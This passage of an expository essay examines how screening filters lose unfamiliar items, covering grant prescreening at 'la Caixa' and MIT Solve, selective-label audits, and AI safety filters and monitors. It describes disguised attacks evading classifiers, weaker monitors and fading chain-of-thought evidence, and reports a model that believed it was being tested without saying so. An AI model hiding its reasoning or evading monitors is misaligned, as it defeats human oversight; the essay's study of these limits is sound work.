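A first-stage mistake does less damage if the next judge would have made it too. *HydroJEV* (Mu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measured both stages in simulations of a city's water network. Abnormal data may come from a cyberattack, a physical fault, an unusual but harmless change in operation, or a broken sensor. Jev, the same kind of fast judge as in the safety test, considered each six-hour record first. If both Jev and a set of hand-written rules chose one of the two harmless explanations, the system accepted Jev's verdict. Otherwise, it sent the record to a slower language model.

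The final test used 200 records of familiar types and 200 of types not used to design the system, with 50 attacks in each set. On the unfamiliar set, the first stage cleared 76 records, including 21 attacks. The system's average F1 across the four causes was still slightly higher than when the language model reviewed every record, because the model recognised few of those attacks itself.

That average hides a loss. The next table counts the attacks that received any verdict other than a harmless one, and so remained under some suspicion:

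| Reviewer | Attacks | Reviewer alone | With the first stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Familiar | 39 of 50 | 37 of 50 |
| GLM-5.2 | Unfamiliar | 20 of 50 | 15 of 50 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Familiar | 38 of 50 | 37 of 50 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Unfamiliar | 30 of 50 | 23 of 50 |

The first stage lost 3–5% of the familiar attacks that the reviewer would have kept under suspicion, but about a quarter of the unfamiliar ones. The reviewers alone dismissed 20 to 30 of the 50 unfamiliar attacks, while the first stage lost only five to seven that they would have kept. This resembles the view that experts are the main obstacle to novel papers, although the reviewers here were language models. The numbers are also small, and Mu and colleagues designed the unfamiliar events to look like events with other causes, so the test can't show whether the attacks were missed because they were unfamiliar or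 because of that resemblance.

The study also shows that a classifier trained on labelled examples can do badly on types of event missing from them. One trained on 200 labelled records had an average F1 of 0.91 on familiar types. When Mu and colleagues retrained it without examples of the type it was tested on, its score fell to about 0.24, close to guessing. Jev, which needed no labelled examples, averaged 0.63. But on wholly new families of events, the fully trained classifier beat Jev, by 0.69 to 0.51. Examples of one kind of event can evidently help with some new kinds, and a general-purpose judge isn't always the safer choice.

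### Coded language and innocent words

Harmful content on social media can become unfamiliar just because people change their vocabulary. *Stronger Together* (2025) describes *algospeak*, wording that people use to avoid automated moderation, such as "unalive" for "kill", and *dog whistles*, coded political messages that appeal to one group without provoking another. A filter that relies only on the literal meanings of words may miss both.

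Updating a list of banned words works only for a while. *Zeitgeist-Aware Multimodal (ZAM) Datasets of Pro-Eating Disorder Short-Form Videos* (2026) explains that users invent new terms to get around each ban, and also use images and sounds that a text filter doesn't examine. The codes change quickly. Some imagery now common in these videos was much less associated with eating disorders before the early 2020s, so a classifier trained on older videos would have had little chance to learn the association.

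A filter trained to catch the new codes can also flag harmless posts, because many people use the same words and images innocently or use algospeak to discuss sensitive subjects without promoting harm. If it treated "unalive" as a sign of danger, it might flag someone writing about grief. It could also flag harmless dialect or reclaimed slurs if most of the training examples containing those words were hostile.

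Tests with misleading words give some idea of how often filters make this mistake. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) tested a new filter on harmless prompts such as "How can I not bomb the test at school?" The filter wrongly flagged 4% of them. A simpler filter might do worse, because the developers tried to make this one consider context. The prompts also came from a benchmark, not from people's everyday posts.

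Kramár and colleagues' tests at Google also included harmless requests that looked suspicious because of their subject, such as questions about past security breaches and requests to check code for weaknesses. The selected probe flagged 6.7% of these, almost ten times its rate for ordinary short prompts, and Flash flagged 14%. Someone learning to defend computers is therefore much more likely to trigger an alarm than the average user.

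Filters that catch more unfamiliar attacks can also flag more harmless prompts. The test by Majhi and colleagues included 100 harmless prompts from an unfamiliar collection. PromptGuard, a ready-made filter, caught practically all of the unfamiliar attacks but also flagged all 100 harmless prompts. Mamba-130M caught 97.5% of the attacks and flagged about 42 of the harmless prompts. The fast classifier and the pattern list together flagged only three harmless prompts but missed 72% of the attacks. Recall on new attacks is therefore of little use for judging a filter unless we also know how often it flags unfamiliar prompts that are harmless.

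### AI systems that check other AI systems

Developers also need to know when an AI system itself does something wrong. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026), monitors can look for mistakes and unauthorised actions, then trigger an automatic safeguard or a human review. But many monitoring techniques are new, and the primer says their limits are poorly understood. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) says that AI monitors are now the main form of oversight for the *agents* (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) that developers use internally.

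The monitor is often weaker than the system it checks, because using a comparable model could double running costs. A weaker monitor can still work when mistakes are easier to recognise than to avoid. The cheap checker that Wang and colleagues tested caught most of the errors they had planted, but people can plant only the kinds of error they have thought of. A more capable system might make a mistake, or take a harmful shortcut, that the weaker model can't follow well enough to flag.

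A stronger monitor doesn't necessarily catch more attacks. In Google's tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro missed 34% of the newly disguised attacks, while the cheaper Flash missed 21%. Pro also raised fewer false alarms on harmless security questions (7% against 14%), so its threshold for flagging seems to have been higher. A monitor's instructions and threshold can matter as much as the model's ability.

Many monitors read what a system writes, including its *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes before it answers or acts. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) warns on behalf of Anthropic's interpretability team that this kind of monitoring may become less effective as models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. OpenAI reported that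 GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought was less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. A monitor could then miss a familiar kind of misbehaviour because the usual evidence is not in the text.

One response is to examine the model's activations. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a language model to describe an activation in words and a second copy to reconstruct the activation from that description. A closer reconstruction implies that the description carried more information. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, these descriptions revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so.

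Such a tool could help with unfamiliar misbehaviour, because nobody has to tell it what to look for. But its training rewards accurate reconstruction, not descriptions that are true or easy to understand, so a plausible description can still be wrong. A person or another model must also recognise that a description is worrying. Anthropic already uses monitors based on such tools, but Lindsey says they aren't yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

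A first-stage judge can also affect the system it checks. If developers reward a model during training whenever a safety judge approves its answers, harmful answers that the judge misses earn the same reward as good ones. Training could then unintentionally make those answers more common. *Jev-as-a-Reward* set out to test for this, so its finding that all of the judge's confident errors were misses matters beyond the 30 answers concerned.

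### Attackers choose to be unfamiliar

Novel attacks and novel papers are unfamiliar for different reasons. Scientists usually write an unusual paper because their idea is unusual, and they would be glad if an editor understood it at once. They can make it look more conventional, as the experiments with AI rewriting showed. An attacker wants to avoid being recognized. If familiar attacks trigger an alarm, the attacker will look for one that doesn't, so the new attack is unfamiliar because of the filter.

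A filter's average recall on new categories may therefore overstate how well it would work in use. Researchers choose which categories to leave out without searching for the filter's worst weakness, while an attacker may keep searching until something works. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their methods don't significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence. Journals face a milder problem, because scientists don't respond to an editor's mistaken rejections by writing more papers of the kind rejected and, if anything, will write fewer.

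Improvements also last longer at a journal than in an attack filter. An editor who learns to appreciate a new method will probably be fairer to the next paper that uses it. But when defenders train a filter on a new attack, they give attackers a reason to abandon that attack. Recall on last year's attacks can then rise without improving on this year's.

Attacks can't be arbitrarily unfamiliar, though. *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open* (2026) describes a trade-off for people who spread harmful messages in coded language. The more they alter their wording, the harder it is for a classifier to detect and for the audience to understand, and past a certain point most people can't follow it. Someone who wants to reach a large public therefore can't disguise their wording as much as a small group with a private code can.

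Attacks on AI models have a similar limit, because the model must still interpret the request well enough to do something harmful. When Kramár and colleagues used a model to disguise attacks, they checked that the new versions still produced harmful answers, since a disguise can turn a harmful request into a harmless one. A filter that examines the answer as well as the prompt could catch a newly worded attack, because the harmful content in the answer may be of a kind the filter already detects.

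## Do people who check a filter's rejections rescue the novel ones?

A person can read through an admission filter's rejections, whereas the attacks an alarm filter misses are scattered through all the traffic it lets through. The usual safeguard for AI screening is therefore to have a person confirm each rejection. CRANE left out this step and promised to look again at its applications only after a backlash, Times Higher Education reported. The person checking may have a lot to correct, since the language model in the Indian test would have rejected more than half of the proposals that the committee wanted experts to see.

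Checking a filter's rejections protects unfamiliar work only if the person checking recognises what the filter missed. Some evidence on whether people do this comes from a Spanish charity and an American start-up competition.

### Three models and two readers

The "la Caixa" Foundation in Barcelona runs an annual competition for biomedical research in Spain and Portugal, with grants of up to €1 million. In *AI-assisted prescreening of biomedical research proposals*, Carbonell Cortés, Parra-Rojas and colleagues (2024) describe how the foundation screens proposals before peer review. Three small language models, pretrained on biomedical text, learned from the full text of past proposals and their reviewers' scores. Each model sorts new proposals into three classes. In 2023, the bottom class covered scores below 5.54 out of 8 and the top class covered scores above 6.19, a cutoff less than a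 point higher.

The system flags a proposal for removal only if all three models put it in the bottom class. This rule would protect an unfamiliar proposal if the models disagreed about it, but they usually agree. In a 2022 trial, 216 of 546 proposals were flagged by at least one model, 160 by at least two, and 116 by all three. Each model flagged 164 on average, or 30%. If the models had flagged proposals independently at that rate, all three would have flagged the same proposal about 15 times. Much of the extra agreement presumably came from proposals that were weak. But all three models learned from the same past proposals, and two of them are versions of the same model, so they probably also make some of the same mistakes.

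Two people who have served on the programme's selection committees then read each flagged proposal. If either has a reasonable doubt about the rejection, the proposal goes to peer review. The foundation encourages them to reinstate a proposal when in doubt, because wrongly removing a good one does more harm than sending reviewers a bad one. Carbonell Cortés and colleagues acknowledge that this reading is superficial.

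The figures for 2025 come from Briefly's *When AI rejects your grant proposal*, which excerpts a report in *Nature*:

| Round | Applications | Flagged | Reinstated | Removed | Reinstated proposals that won a grant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 (trial) | 546 | 116 | 30 (26%) | 86 | 0 |
| 2023 | 493 | 98 | 35 (36%) | 63 | 0 |
| 2025 | 714 | 122 | 46 (38%) | 76 | Unknown |

### What the readers rescued

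The 2022 trial is unusually informative because every proposal went through ordinary peer review, including the 86 that the foundation would have removed. The filter did well by this standard, since only one of the 86 won a grant, while a random 86 would have included four or five winners.

The human check did not improve that result. The readers reinstated 30 proposals, none of which reached the interview stage, and confirmed the removal of the one rejected proposal that won a grant. The models alone would have lost the same winner, and peer reviewers would have had 30 fewer proposals to read.

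In 2023, one of the 35 reinstated proposals reached an interview and none won a grant. If the 65 reinstated proposals from the two rounds had been typical of the competition, about ten would have reached interviews and about four would have won. The models had evidently classified most of these proposals correctly as weak, at least as the foundation's reviewers judged them. The results were similar for the 2023 proposals that only one or two models had flagged. These went straight to peer review, and only one reached an interview, but it didn't win a grant.

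In 2025, reviewers received 638 proposals and the foundation funded 34. We don't know whether any of the 46 reinstated proposals were among those funded. If they had the same chance as the others, we would expect two or three to have won, with about an 8% chance that none did. According to Briefly, Bouzón-Arnáiz of the foundation said the removed proposals had "no chance of being finally selected". That is a slight exaggeration, because the trial would have removed one winning proposal.

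That wrongly rejected proposal is also the best evidence about unfamiliar work. The readers in the trial had been told that their pile included a few proposals the models hadn't flagged. There were 13, and the readers rejected one that later won a grant. Carbonell Cortés and colleagues say that both wrongly rejected projects were described very differently from what usually succeeds in the competition. Peer reviewers had mixed opinions of the one the models had flagged, because some thought its impact would be too local.

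Both mistakes therefore involved unusual proposals, as we'd expect if checkers struggle with unfamiliar work as the filter does. But two cases can't establish a pattern, and it's easy to find something unusual about a project after learning that a filter wrongly rejected it. The foundation didn't measure the novelty of the other proposals, and a project with a local impact doesn't have to contain a new idea.

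The trial also measured every proposal by whether it won a grant, so it couldn't identify good unfamiliar proposals that the peer reviewers rejected.

### Why experienced readers might agree with the filter

The foundation knows that its models may flag projects that are "too special or innovative", because they assess proposals only by their statistical resemblance to earlier ones. The foundation relies on its readers to recognise the value of these projects. But the readers' experience also comes from the kind of project that usually wins, so their judgments and the models' results are based on much the same past selections.

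At a workshop after the trial, the readers asked for instructions that put much more emphasis on this risk. They also worried that knowing an algorithm had rejected a proposal would prejudice them, and discussed whether the foundation should hide the rejection from them. Carbonell Cortés and colleagues argue against hiding it, because readers would then have to evaluate the whole proposal, which is the work the filter is meant to save, instead of only looking for grounds for doubt.

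Agreeing with the algorithm is also easier than overruling it, because a reader who overrules it may have to justify the decision. The foundation hoped to offset this by stressing that wrongful removals are the more serious mistake. In 2024, applicants still couldn't contest a removal that the readers had confirmed.

### GPT-4's verdicts at MIT Solve

Everyone who read a flagged proposal in Barcelona knew the algorithm's likely verdict, so the trial can't show whether that knowledge changed their decisions. An experiment at MIT Solve can show the effect of such knowledge. MIT Solve runs competitions for start-ups that use technology to address social problems, and its staff normally reject about half of the entries before outside judges see any.

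For *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues randomly selected 48 of the 531 entries to a 2024 competition on access to health care. They recruited 228 people to screen these entries, and the screeners made 3,002 decisions. Of the screeners, 72 were MIT Solve staff, judges or affiliates, and the other 156 were students or recent graduates, including 113 business undergraduates.

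The screeners worked under randomly assigned conditions: no AI advice, GPT-4's verdict on each entry, or the verdict with GPT-4's reasons. Even those without advice could open an AI-written summary of each entry. An on-screen timer counted down from two and a half minutes per entry. The three objective criteria were whether the project had reached the prototype stage, addressed the challenge and depended on technology. The two subjective criteria were whether the application was complete and intelligible, and whether it was good enough to be worth an outside judge's time.

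The researchers made GPT-4 strict. They told it to reject anything that didn't clearly meet a criterion, and set its cut-off to suit the organisers' aim of rejecting more than half of the entries. It passed 20 of the 48 entries (42%), while screeners without AI advice passed 68%. Screeners who saw its verdict passed 62%, and those who also saw its reasons passed 57%. Overall, screeners with AI advice were 9 percentage points more likely to fail an entry than those without it.

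The next table shows how often screeners passed an entry, depending on what GPT-4 had decided:

| GPT-4's verdict | No advice | Verdict only | Verdict and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 78% | 88% | 88% |
| Fail on an objective criterion | 41% | 18% | 21% |
| Fail on a subjective criterion | 76% | 56% | 45% |

The reasons made a clear difference only when GPT-4 failed an entry on a subjective criterion, where they lowered the pass rate by a further 12 points. Overall, the advice influenced experts about as much as everyone else, so hiring more knowledgeable checkers might not have helped.

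A later version of the study, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), reports that AI advice made screeners 19% more likely to agree with GPT-4, especially when it recommended rejection. In the earlier figures, agreement with GPT-4's rejections rose from 38% to 60% when screeners saw only its verdict and to 65% when they also saw its reasons, while agreement with its passes rose only from 78% to 88%.

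That doesn't necessarily mean people find advice to reject more persuasive. They already agreed with most of the passes, so agreement had less room to rise. The advice eliminated about 45% of the disagreements over passes and 35% to 44% of those over rejections, so by this measure people were no more inclined to follow advice to reject. They rejected more entries because GPT-4 recommended rejection so often, and a more lenient cut-off might have led the same people to pass more entries. Lane and colleagues call the cut-off somewhat arbitrary.

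They also suggest that closer attention protects people from bad advice, but the figures don't really support this. They say screeners who had seen GPT-4's reasons were more likely to overrule its objective rejections if they clicked around the application more. But among those screeners, more clicking still went with fewer passes, though the link was weaker than among people without advice. Someone who already doubted a verdict might also click more to look for evidence, so the data can't show that closer reading caused anyone to overrule GPT-4.

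### Did the advice cost any unconventional ideas?

Judges from MIT Solve separately rated the 48 entries for innovativeness, feasibility, impact and fit with the challenge. If AI advice had led screeners to reject the more innovative entries, the ones they passed should have had lower ratings for innovativeness. In fact they had higher ones. When people worked without advice, the entries they passed averaged 0.15 points more for innovativeness than those they failed. The gap was 0.37 points with GPT-4's verdict and 0.31 with its reasons as well. Both kinds of advice also widened the gaps in feasibility and impact. (All 3,002 decisions concerned the same 48 entries, so these results are less certain than the number of decisions suggests.)

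A stricter screener can pass better entries on average and still lose more of the best ones, so these averages are reassuring only about typical decisions. Suppose 10 of the 48 entries are outstanding. If people without advice pass 33 entries, including eight of the ten, 24% of what they pass is outstanding. If people with advice pass 27, including seven of the ten, the share rises to 26%, even though they have lost one more outstanding entry.

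The 2025 version warns that showing screeners the reasons for a verdict "may" increase the rejection of "high-potential unconventional solutions". Charles Ayoubi, a co-author of the study, described the evidence in ESSEC Knowledge's *The Human-AI Oversight Paradox*. GPT-4 failed some entries that experts rated highly. Screeners who saw only the verdict overruled it on these entries 80% of the time, compared with 40% for those who also saw the reasons.

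This large drop probably concerns very few entries. Across all 28 entries that GPT-4 failed, screeners overruled about 40% of verdicts without reasons and 35% with them. A 40-point drop for just four entries, with no change for the other 24, would account for the whole difference. The affected group could be much larger only if the reasons had made screeners more willing to overrule GPT-4 on other entries. Ayoubi's figures also concern entries that experts rated highly, which may not be unconventional. The figures are moderate evidence that persuasive reasons can stop people from rescuing a good entry, and much weaker evidence that novel entries are affected most.

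The newest version of the study makes a stronger claim. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, reports that the reasons substantially increased false negatives, as judged by an expert panel. The panel had four members, according to Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a post by a consultancy, and four other experts might have identified different mistakes. Wright calls all 228 screeners experienced, but most were students or recent graduates.

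The versions also differ on whether AI advice improved decisions when it came with reasons. In the 2025 version, people who got the AI's verdict did better than people alone, with or without the reasons, and the reasons added no further benefit. In the newest version, only the verdict without reasons improved decisions. In both, the reasons made people more likely to follow the AI's advice but not more accurate. All of these comparisons use experts' opinions of the entries, not the projects' later results, so entries counted as wrongly rejected might still have failed.

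### Who checks, and what they see

The readers at "la Caixa" reversed 38% of the algorithm's rejections in 2025, and the screeners at MIT Solve reversed 35–40% of GPT-4's. These rates aren't directly comparable, because "la Caixa" reinstates a proposal if either of its two readers doubts the rejection. If those readers judged independently, each would have reversed about 21% of the rejections. Under the same rule, pairs of independent screeners at MIT Solve would have reversed 58% of GPT-4's rejections, even after seeing its reasons.

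One reason for the difference may be that "la Caixa" had fewer good proposals to rescue. Its models flagged between 17% and 21% of the applications in each round, whereas GPT-4 failed 58% of the entries. A filter that rejects only the weakest fifth will seldom reject an excellent proposal unless it makes a bad misjudgment. When a filter rejects more than half, many of the rejected entries will be respectable, and people can rescue some of those without being especially good at recognizing novelty.

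The checkers also differed. Those at "la Caixa" were former committee members who could reinstate a proposal just because they had a doubt. Most of those at MIT Solve had no connection with the competition, and they had only a few minutes to judge each entry against five criteria. MIT Solve normally has two people screen each entry and discuss any disagreement, so its usual process might have corrected some of the mistakes made in the experiment.

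The information checkers see may matter as much as the choice of checkers. "La Caixa" has developed charts that show which sections of a proposal the models rate as strong or weak, based on the probability that the proposal belongs in the bottom class. The foundation also plans further work on explaining the algorithm (Carbonell Cortés and Bouzon Arnaiz, 2025, *Innovative approaches to improve research assessment*). The MIT Solve experiment is a reason to test any such explanation on readers first, since it could make them less likely to rescue a proposal. A chart is less persuasive than a written argument, though, so its effect could be smaller.

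The foundation also plans to give the public access to the algorithm. An applicant with an unusual project could then learn in advance that the models would flag it, and might rewrite the proposal to look more conventional.

Screeners also have reason to be careful with an AI's explanations, which can be wrong even when people agree with its decision. MIT Solve's *Did AI Get It Right?* reports on an AI tool that the organization later put into use. Among entries that both the AI and people had failed, staff found at least one of the AI's listed reasons wrong 53% of the time. They judged 63% of its longer written explanations clear and accurate enough to send to applicants. A screener who relied on the AI's reasons could be right to reject an entry but learn something false about it, and might apply the same mistaken reasoning to the next one.

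The tool's verdicts were more reliable than its reasons. It sorts entries into "pass", "fail" and "to review", and staff decide only the last group. When they audited 80 of its automatic passes and fails, they agreed with 70. Of the other ten, the tool had passed eight that people failed and failed two that people passed. On a second look, staff decided that the tool had been right about one of those two, and they thought the other wouldn't have reached the semifinals anyway. MIT Solve doesn't say how many of the 80 were fails, so we can't calculate how often a fail was wrong.

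At "la Caixa", people check the proposals that all three models put in the bottom class. At MIT Solve, people now spend their time on the entries the tool is unsure about, and only 3% of those reached the semifinals. If the tool confidently fails an unfamiliar entry, nobody reads it unless an audit includes it.

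## Can the loss be measured and reduced?

MIT Solve knows that its tool rejected two entries that people passed, because staff read a sample of its decisions. Most organisations don't check, so they learn how good an item was only if the first stage passed it. They can estimate their losses by asking experts to judge some of the rejected items, or by finding records of rejected items that experts have already judged.

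### Why a filter confirms its own taste

Researchers call this the *selective labels* problem. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) explains it with bail decisions. A court learns whether a defendant will fail to appear only if the judge releases that defendant, so nobody can fully check a program that would have released different people. According to *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), medicine has an older name for a closely related problem, *verification bias*. If only patients who already look ill get the definitive test, the cases that a quick examination misses seldom enter the statistics on that examination's accuracy.

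A filter that learns from past experts can have the same problem. *Large Language Models Augment or Substitute Human Experts in Idea Screening* (Yang, Borah and colleagues, 2025) used data from a platform whose experts had rated 74,436 advertising and product ideas in 153 contests. The experts put a small set of promising ideas forward for further review, and clients made the final selections. Combining a language model with a program trained on the experts' ratings and the clients' selections reduced evaluation effort by 28.4%. Most of the reduction came from weighting the experts' scores to match clients' preferences better.

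If an unusual idea got low ratings and never reached the client, the data would contain no evidence that the client might have liked it. A program trained on those data would learn to treat the low ratings as correct. The reported savings show how efficiently the system reproduces past choices, not how novel the ideas were or how well they later sold.

Another filter for idea contests penalises unfamiliar wording. Bell, Pescher and colleagues (2026), in *Smarter Idea Selection*, measure how far an idea's vocabulary departs from the words common in the same contest. Oddly worded ideas are often vague or off topic, so this measure helps on average. In 21 contests with 4,191 ideas, their best model removed 44% of the ideas, including 14% of the good ones. The original study, *Can AI Help in Ideation?*, says the measure "screens out atypical ideas". Bell and colleagues warn that some fringe ideas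 lead to new product categories, and advise companies to reject fewer ideas in new fields.

An idea counted as good if it made the contest's shortlist, so the 14% leaves out any atypical idea whose value the experts had missed. Once a company relies on such a filter, its experts no longer see most of the atypical ideas, so the next set of training data will contain fewer atypical successes.

*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) gives an extreme example of where this can lead. Every applicant would succeed if accepted, and nine-tenths are of type A and one-tenth of type B. The model has a single setting, which runs from zero to some maximum. It accepts everyone at zero but only type B at any higher setting. Training on everyone's results would set it to zero. But if the setting starts even slightly above zero, the only results available come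 from type B applicants, who all succeed, and retraining on those results pushes the setting to its maximum. The model then predicts as strongly as it can that type A applicants will fail, although it has never accepted one.

The usual statistical correction gives extra weight to accepted items that resemble the rejected ones. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, explain that such corrections often fail, even when the data include everything the decision-maker saw. If editors reject every paper of a certain kind, there are no accepted examples to weight. De-Arteaga et al. propose using cases on which experts consistently agree. This works if the experts are right, but if they all undervalue the same kind of work, that work would be labeled bad in the data.

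Valdrighi and colleagues suggest assuming the worst about each rejected item, within whatever range of success rates seems possible. They prove that this limits how much a model retrained once can differ from the model that full information would have produced. The limit grows with the share of items rejected and with the width of the range. For a kind of item that nobody has tried, the range could run from 0% to 100%, and the guarantee would be weak. Someone has to look at rejected items to narrow the range.

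### The elusion test

American lawyers routinely measure how much a document search has missed. Each side in a lawsuit may have to search millions of documents and hand over the relevant ones. In an *elusion test*, the party that did the search reviews a random sample of the documents it set aside as irrelevant, as the law firm Sidley explains. In a patent dispute over a portable fan, a sample of 2,397 such documents contained two that the plaintiff should have handed over, according to the ruling on FindLaw. At that elusion rate of 0.08%, a set of 500,000 rejected documents would contain about 400 relevant ones.

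A journal or funder can use the same method by giving experts an *audit sample*, which is a random selection of the items its first stage didn't send on. Suppose the first stage set aside *N* items and sent on *G* good ones, and that experts find *k* good items in an audit sample of *n*. Then

estimated good items lost = *N* × *k* ÷ *n*,

estimated recall = *G* ÷ (*G* + good items lost).

For example, suppose a funder set aside 10,000 proposals and sent on 200 good ones, and that three of 300 audited proposals should have gone on. The elusion rate is 1%, so the funder lost about 100 good proposals and its recall is 200 ÷ 300, or 67%. But three is a small number, and another sample might easily have contained one or six. The 95% range for the elusion rate is about 0.2% to 2.9%, so the true loss could be anywhere from about 20 to 290 proposals. A larger audit with the same elusion rate gives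 a more useful answer:

| Proposals audited | Good ones found | Estimated recall | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 3 | 67% | 41–91% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 67% | 52–81% |
| 3,000 | 30 | 67% | 58–75% |

Even if an audit finds no good proposals in its sample, the filter may have rejected many. If the true elusion rate were 1%, a sample of 300 would contain no good proposals about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰). The funder could therefore conclude only that the rate was probably below about 1%, which still allows for 100 lost proposals and a recall of 67%.

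The precision of a recall estimate also depends on how many good items the first stage sent on. ACEDS's *There is no one size fits all sample size*, from an association of specialists in legal document searches, describes a sample of 1,078 documents that also contains three missed ones, but the 95% range for recall is much narrower, at 83% to 99%. This is partly because the sample is larger. The search had also found about 4,000 relevant documents and set aside about 100,000, so even the highest plausible number of missed documents is small compared with the number found. Funders and selective journals usually reject many submissions and accept few, which makes recall harder to measure.

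### Losses after the first stage

An elusion test can't detect the mistakes reviewers make on the items they see. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* gives an example with five million documents. A program sends one million of them to human reviewers, who mark 250,000 as relevant. An elusion test suggests the program's rejects include another 80,000 relevant documents, so recall appears to be 250,000 ÷ 330,000, or 76%. But a sample of the reviewers' decisions shows that only 225,000 of the documents they marked were relevant, and that they wrongly discarded 300,000 others. Actual recall is 225,000 ÷ 605,000, or 37%.

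The example is invented, and its author has advised plaintiffs who want stricter checks, but real searches have shown similar gaps. ACEDS quotes a June 2026 study by the law firm Redgrave in which an elusion test put a search program's recall at 100%. When an expert reviewed a random sample of all the documents, without knowing how each had been classified, the recall of the whole process was 64%. The sample contained no relevant documents that the program had rejected, so the human reviewers had missed the other 36%. Courts in two large American cases have refused to accept an elusion test as the only check.

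A journal that audits only its desk rejections could make the same mistake. If referees are harder on novelty than editors are, most of the lost novel papers will be among those that referees rejected. Auditing both kinds of rejection would show where the losses occur, as long as the auditors don't share the referees' tastes.

ACEDS warns that auditors may be biased if they know that every document they review was rejected. A journal could avoid this by mixing the audited papers with ordinary submissions and not telling referees which are which.

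An organisation can have a good estimate of its recall and still not know whether that recall is high enough. Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues write in *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review* that American federal courts have rarely addressed what counts as a successful search. Journals and funders have no agreed standard either.

### Why unfamiliar items need their own sample

A random audit contains few unfamiliar items, so it can miss a serious problem with them. Suppose that 1,000 of the funder's 10,000 rejected proposals are unfamiliar, and that 20 of those are good. The first stage also passed 20 good unfamiliar proposals, so its recall on unfamiliar proposals is 50%. It passed 180 good familiar proposals and rejected 80, so its recall on those is 69%.

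An audit of 300 proposals would include about 30 unfamiliar ones, and there is a 55% chance (0.98³⁰) that none of those would be good. So the funder would probably see no sign that it was losing half of its best unfamiliar proposals.

If the funder instead audited 300 of the unfamiliar proposals, it would expect to find six good ones. That would put recall on unfamiliar work at 50%, with a range of roughly 32% to 73%. The range includes the 69% recall for familiar work, so the funder still couldn't be confident that it was treating unfamiliar proposals worse. Experts might have to read all 1,000 to settle the question for that round. Or the funder could combine audits from several rounds, as long as its first stage didn't change much in between.

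Someone must also decide which proposals are unfamiliar, and measures of novelty often disagree. Choosing the measure before the audit begins is safest, because a funder could otherwise try several and report the one that gave the smallest loss.

Random audits work much less well for alarm filters because attacks are so rare. If one prompt in 10,000 is a short, direct attack, Google's probe would miss about nine attacks in every million prompts. The developers would then have to audit about 330,000 unflagged prompts to have a 95% chance of finding one attack. That is too many for any team of people, but a larger model could check them and pass on only the suspicious ones. However, Gemini 2.5 Flash missed a fifth of the newly disguised attacks in Google's tests, so an audit by such a model would underestimate the losses that matter most here. People's time is better spent auditing the prompts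 least like the training data, though this would miss new attacks that look ordinary.

### Learning from reviews that already exist

A filter's recall is easiest to measure before anyone relies on it. The "la Caixa" Foundation measured its filter's recall at that stage, in a 2022 trial that required little extra expert time because every proposal was going through peer review anyway.

A test funded by UKRI takes a similar approach with past applications. Francesco Osborne's team received about £200,000 for the 12-month project, according to *SKM nets UKRI grant to put AI in the grant-review driving seat*, published by KMi, a research institute at the Open University. The team planned to test AI in four roles: triaging low-quality proposals, acting as a third reviewer, summarising other reviews, and scoring criteria such as originality. It aimed to publish a blueprint for funders by October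 2026.

The team has rare access to both funded and unfunded applications. If panels also reviewed the unfunded ones, the team can check whether an AI triage would have rejected proposals that panels rated highly. But the planned measures are consistency, turnaround time and reviewers' workload. To measure the effect on novel work, the team would also have to report recall separately for unfamiliar applications. The data are much less informative about research results, because many unfunded projects never go ahead.

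Researchers can also judge a random sample of all the items by hand before using a filter. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Emergency Department Overcrowding*, a review of medical research, did this for two language models that screened studies by title and abstract. The models' recall was 67.5% and 80%, and the researchers decided that neither should exclude studies without a person's approval.

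Another method compares strict and lenient human screeners. In *Hiring as Exploration*, Li, Raymond and Bergman (2025) studied 88,666 job applications to a large American company, which rejected 95% of applicants on their résumés alone. The company assigned applicants to recruiters roughly at random, and some recruiters were much stricter than others. The people strict recruiters chose to interview were hired no more often than those chosen by lenient recruiters. They should have been hired more often if the strict recruiters were weeding out weaker applicants, so the extra rejections saved interviews without improving the quality of those interviewed.

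A journal could run the same test if it assigned manuscripts to editors at random. Editors can differ widely in strictness, as the three at the International Journal of Public Health did. If the papers that the strictest editor sent out did no better with referees than those the most lenient editor sent out, the journal would know that it was rejecting too many good papers. The method needs no extra reviews, but it can't detect the loss of papers that every editor would reject, which may include the most unfamiliar ones.

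### Choosing some items in order to learn

A filter can also reduce the selective labels problem by deliberately sending on some items that it is unsure about. Li, Raymond and Bergman tested this idea by comparing two algorithms for choosing whom to interview. The conventional one picked the applicants most likely to be hired, judging by past interviews. The exploring one gave each applicant a score of

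predicted chance of being hired + 1.96 × *B*,

where *B* is a bonus for being unlike past interviewees. In full,

*B* = √((*x* − *x̄*)′ *V*⁻¹ (*x* − *x̄*)).

Here *x* lists the applicant's characteristics, *x̄* is the average applicant, and *V* measures how much each characteristic has varied among the people in the training data. If an applicant differs from the others by a single rare trait, and *n* past interviewees shared it, *B* is about 1 ÷ √*n*, so the bonus shrinks as the company interviews more people with the trait. With 100 such interviewees, *B* is 0.10. An applicant with a predicted chance of 8% then scores 0.08 + 0.196, or about 0.28, and ranks above a conventional applicant with a predicted chance of 20% and almost no bonus. With 400, the bonus is half as large, and if the prediction is still 8%, the applicant scores about 0.18 and ranks below the conventional applicant.

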